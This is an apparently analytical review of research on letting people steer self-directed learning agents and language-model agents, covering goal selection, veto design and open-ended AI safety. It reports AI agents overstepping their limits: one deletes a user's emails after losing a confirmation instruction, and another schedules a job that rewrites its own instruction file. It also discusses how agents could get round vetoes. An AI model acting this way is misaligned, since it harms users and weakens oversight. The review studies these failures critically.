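Adoption has the most support, though less than it appears to have in the table. In IMAGINE, the partner can make grasping a rose a goal only after the agent has grasped one. Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown IMAGINE following an instruction. GANGSTR's designers gave it no way to refuse a suggestion, so its perfect acceptance record isn't an experimental finding.

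### The case that teaching helps

Sigaud and colleagues expect teaching to let people with no technical training direct an agent, much as parents influence children they cannot fully control. In presenting IMAGINE, Colas and colleagues argue that descriptions in ordinary language suit this purpose well. A person can describe what a robot has done just by noticing it, but to give an instruction she has to know what the robot might be able to do. Someone who never thought of asking a robot to water the plants can still say "you watered the plant" when it does so by accident, and the robot can then make that a goal.

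Teaching may also take little work. Akakzia and colleagues stress that their partner never demonstrates anything or touches the blocks, and that it runs out of suggestions well before training ends. Finally, goals that come from people should be understandable to them. IMAGINE's goals are sentences and GANGSTR's are relations such as "above" and "close", so a person could look up what the agent is trying to do. Both groups write that they believe making it easier for people to intervene in a robot's learning is a step towards safer robots, but neither tested this.

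The partners in these experiments were programs, so the results cannot show whether untrained people would manage as well. Sigaud and colleagues note that such people tend to teach in ways that violate the assumptions of reinforcement learning algorithms. Few interventions sufficed for GANGSTR, but its partner was teaching it to master every arrangement of blocks, which the agent was already built to do, so the partner never had to steer it away from other goals. Readable goals help only if the agent's test for success matches the words, and IMAGINE's test was much less accurate for goals the partner had never described.

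### How much practice a described goal gets

IMAGINE takes half of its goals from the list of those it knows and half from those it has imagined. Within each list, every goal has the same chance. If the partner had described all 256 achievable goals, the agent would choose any one of them with probability

1/2 × 1/256 ≈ 0.2%

In the experiments, the partner never described 64 of the goals, which left 192 on the list. The agent chose each of these in about one episode in 384. If the partner said "you grasped a red rose" a hundred times, the agent would not choose that goal more often, because the list holds each sentence only once, though the success function would get more examples of grasped roses. Hindsight relabelling adds some practice, but the amount depends on what the agent happens to do, so the partner cannot use it directly to favour roses.

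In *Help Me Explore*, GANGSTR reserves half of its solo episodes for rehearsing suggestions it has failed at, as long as it has any. IMAGINE also takes half of its goals from the partner's descriptions, but GANGSTR can give the partner more influence because it divides its half among a shorter list. With a single failed pair of goals in memory, GANGSTR spends half of its solo episodes on that pair. With ten pairs, each gets 5 per cent, and with 192 pairs each would get 0.26 per cent, the same as a described goal in IMAGINE. A partner that wants to direct GANGSTR's practice should therefore make few suggestions at a time.

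The extra practice is also temporary. According to Sigaud and colleagues, the agent rehearses a pair until it has mastered it. After that, the goal is one of up to 70,000 known configurations, all equally likely to be chosen. Once the agent knows them all and has no failed pairs left, it would choose that goal about once in 70,000 solo episodes. It may still be able to build the structure, but it will hardly ever do so unless someone asks.

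### Goals that the partner cannot take back

Both agents add goals as they learn, and neither design lets the partner remove one. IMAGINE's partner could stop mentioning a goal that the agent often achieves, but, as calculated earlier, the agent can then begin to count its successes as failures. The goal would stay on the list with the same chance of selection, so the agent would keep practising it without ever registering success, which is worse than either keeping the goal or dropping it.

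Imagined goals take the agent further from what its partner wanted. Once IMAGINE knows all the described goals, it can imagine 136 sentences as goals, of which 80 are meaningless or impossible, such as growing a lamp. It chooses imagined goals half the time, so about 29 per cent of all its episodes go to those 80. Each imagined goal also gets more practice than each described one (0.37 per cent of episodes against 0.26), because there are fewer imagined goals.

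Colas and colleagues regard inventing goals as a strength because it leads the agent to explore beyond what its partner finds relevant. To filter out meaningless goals, they suggest training several success functions and discarding goals for which the functions give different results. This could remove "grow red lamp", but it would keep a clear but unwanted goal, such as picking up a kitchen knife, if the functions agreed on what counts as success.

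A teacher also does not need to be right to influence an agent. IMAGINE's partner gave only accurate descriptions, and the researchers left unreliable ones to future work. GANGSTR would pursue a harmful arrangement as readily as a useful one. Making an agent easier to teach therefore makes it easier for anyone to teach, including someone who is mistaken or hostile. The problem is worse when lessons persist, because the agent would retain the bad ones too.

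### Arbitration and vetoes

Designers could add the missing controls, such as arbitration or a veto. With arbitration, which Sigaud and colleagues want in future agents, the agent would weigh a partner's goals against its own. This would give the agent more discretion, so it could resist a bad teacher but also a good one. A veto would instead let a person forbid a goal, which gives the final say to whoever holds it. The experiments on IMAGINE, DECSTR and GANGSTR tested neither control.

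A veto would also be harder to build than it sounds. Suppose a person deleted "grow red lion" from IMAGINE's list of known goals. The agent can imagine any of the goals its partner describes, and it leaves them off its imagined list only because they are already on the known list. It would therefore probably reconstruct the deleted sentence from the remaining ones. The goal would then be one of 137 imagined goals instead of one of 192 known ones, and its share of practice would rise from 0.26 to about 0.36 per cent.

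A working veto would need a separate list of forbidden goals that the agent checks whenever it imagines a goal or relabels old experience. Even a list that blocked the goal "grow a red lion" would not stop the agent from growing one while pursuing "grow any animal". GANGSTR has a similar problem because it breaks hard goals into intermediate ones. If a person forbade stacks of four, the agent could still build one on the way to a stack of five. To prevent these outcomes, the veto would have to apply to the results of the agent's actions as well as its choice of goals.

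In IMAGINE, the partner sets out the objects for each goal the agent announces, so it already has one way to intervene. It could block a goal it disapproved of by withholding an object the goal requires, such as a lamp. This would waste the episode without changing the agent, and it would work only where the partner controls the surroundings.

### Language models that choose their own goals

Language-model agents can take instructions in ordinary language, and several recent studies let them set their own tasks. Most of these studies examined what the agents do without guidance, so their evidence on steering is indirect.

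Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) ran the most direct test in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small language model, tools for reading and writing files, and a memory file that persisted between runs. The agent proposed a task at the start of each run and then tried to solve it. If the user supplied a task, the agent could modify or replace it, which is a simple form of arbitration. The researchers did not report how often it overruled the user.

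Left alone, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator and several programs that check for prime or square numbers, all common exercises in training data. When users occasionally asked for more novel tasks, it adjusted its choice in the next run. But it did not save the feedback, so the change soon disappeared. This might be easy to fix, since the researchers could have saved the feedback themselves. Telling the agent to record each task, its actions and the outcome had already made its later tasks more varied. The study was qualitative and included no success rates.

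Larger models have strong habits that a person steering them would have to work against. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each for ten cycles, giving them persistent memory and telling them they could do what they wanted. Seven of the 18 agents carried out projects, such as designing an algorithm based on ant trails. Four ran experiments on their own behaviour, and seven wrote philosophy about their own nature. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Only Grok 4 showed all three patterns.

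A human operator could reply to these agents but normally could not write first. When the operator questioned a loose connection that one Opus agent had drawn to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, the agent conceded the point and turned to scientific theories instead. This is a single case, but it shows that a brief objection can redirect a self-chosen project. How often the operator could object depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 sent the operator 8.3 messages per run on average, while o3 sent only 0.7, so an operator limited to replying would often have had no chance to influence o3.

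Molinaro and colleagues tested a different kind of guidance in their potion-brewing game by instructing models to act as a human participant. They ran each model 50 times, with 144 free choices of potion in the main part of each run. The instruction helped little overall. It also made Gemini 2.5 Pro repeat its previous choice less often than people did, although it had done so about as often as people without the instruction.

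The order of the menu influenced the models' goals. Most models favoured the first potion listed, while Qwen3 32B favoured later ones. People showed no such preference. Whoever writes the list may therefore steer the agent without intending to. Asking Qwen to reason step by step removed its preference on average, so this bias may not be hard to correct.

### Assigned goals after thirty hours of play

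An agent with a long history of pursuing its own goals might be slower to take up someone else's. The island study by Cloos and colleagues gives some evidence. Thirteen agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 each spent 30 hours on the island without human intervention. Their sessions restarted every hour, but their notes carried over. One agent drew a figure on the ground in 25 consecutive sessions, checking its notes each time to find a shape it had not yet made.

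The researchers then gave each agent a fresh copy of the island and one hour to work on an assigned goal. They compared the results with those of 13 agents that had never seen the island.

| Assigned goal | After 30 hours of play | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build many five-block towers | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Put objects on the highest point | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
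| Throw a block onto the highest point | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores | Similar scores |

After thirty hours of play, the agents generally still worked on an assigned goal, and what they had learned usually helped. But each assignment came as the opening message of a new session, never in the middle of an agent's own project, so the study did not test whether agents would drop a project of their own to take on an assigned goal.

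The study does show how a person might undo what such an agent has learned. The language model's weights never changed, so everything the agents learned on the island was stored in their text files. One agent had discovered that throwing a rock hard enough produced more blocks. When the researchers erased every mention of this from its notes, it built two towers instead of six, while its scores on the other goals stayed about the same. Another agent had wrongly concluded that it should throw blocks into place instead of setting them down. Erasing that belief let it build taller towers.

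This is much easier than correcting IMAGINE, where a bad lesson is spread across the weights of a neural network. A person could search an agent's notes for a mistaken or hostile teacher's advice and delete it. But deleting the knowledge would leave the agent's disposition to pursue a goal intact, and the agent could rediscover what it had lost. The notes also grew steadily, and the agents seldom deleted any, so checking them would take more and more work.

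Cloos and colleagues warn that self-direction can conflict with following instructions and could weaken human oversight. They recommend letting agents play only in safe, monitored settings and expecting strict obedience elsewhere. Their agents switched from play to an assigned task, but the study did not test whether an agent would stay within the limits of a task when it had the chance to play.

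### Whether safety has to come first

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers must deal with the safety of open-ended AI before anyone deploys it. They call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that are both novel and learnable to an observer. To define novelty, they imagine an observer who stops learning at time t. M_t stands for the observer's predictions at that point, A_t′ for what the system produces at a later time t′, and L for the error in predicting it. The system is novel if, for every t′, there is a still later time t* with

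E[L(M_t, A_t′)] < E[L(M_t, A_t*)]

In other words, the system always eventually produces something harder to predict. It is learnable if watching it for longer improves the observer's predictions.

A safety test covers what the system has produced so far or what the testers can foresee. If the system will always produce things they could not foresee, passing the test today is weak evidence of how it will behave later. Guidance goes out of date for the same reason, so people have to keep renewing it.

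Open-endedness challenges the claim that light intervention is enough. GANGSTR's partner could stop early because there were finitely many block configurations and it had a map of them all. IMAGINE's goals are also limited, to 192 described and 136 imagined. An observer could eventually learn everything either agent would try, so neither is open-ended in the strict sense. If an agent kept inventing new kinds of goal, its teacher could never finish teaching it.

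Novelty alone does not make an agent dangerous, however. An agent that draws a new shape every hour is hard to predict but harmless. Sheth and colleagues accept that the definition alone does not show that such systems will conflict with human values. For evidence of harm, they rely partly on reports about OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents. In one case, a user told an agent to ask for confirmation before acting, but the software discarded this instruction when it compressed the agent's working memory. The agent then began deleting the user's emails, and the user could not stop it remotely.

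Under the four tests, this was a failure of persistence, like the lost feedback in the study by Nachkov and colleagues but with worse consequences. The agent was working on a task for its user, so the case does not show that self-chosen goals are the problem. In another reported case, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file describing how it should behave. Its user noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. That case is closer to the worry about self-direction, since the agent was changing the text that was meant to guide it.

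The best answer to Sheth and colleagues is that open-ended exploration can itself make systems safer, because it finds failures that fixed tests miss. In the island study, for example, six agents discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump flies much higher, which the simulator's designers had not known. A developer would want to learn of such a loophole in a simulation rather than after release. Holding back open-ended agents until they are shown to be safe could therefore delay one of the tools for showing that they are.

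Sheth and colleagues reply that safety analysis is still needed despite these benefits, since the same exploration can also produce failures that are harder to predict. This reply is good where deployment is concerned, but weaker as a reason to hold back research. Their own position on research is inconsistent, since they first say that the risks must be addressed "before further development" but later deny wanting to constrain development broadly.

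Letting the agent explore in a simulation before it is deployed would satisfy both sides if it stopped setting new goals once in use. If it kept setting them, the simulation tests would gradually stop applying, and users would need a reliable way to make it drop a goal. The experiments with IMAGINE, GANGSTR and the island agents did not test for such a method.
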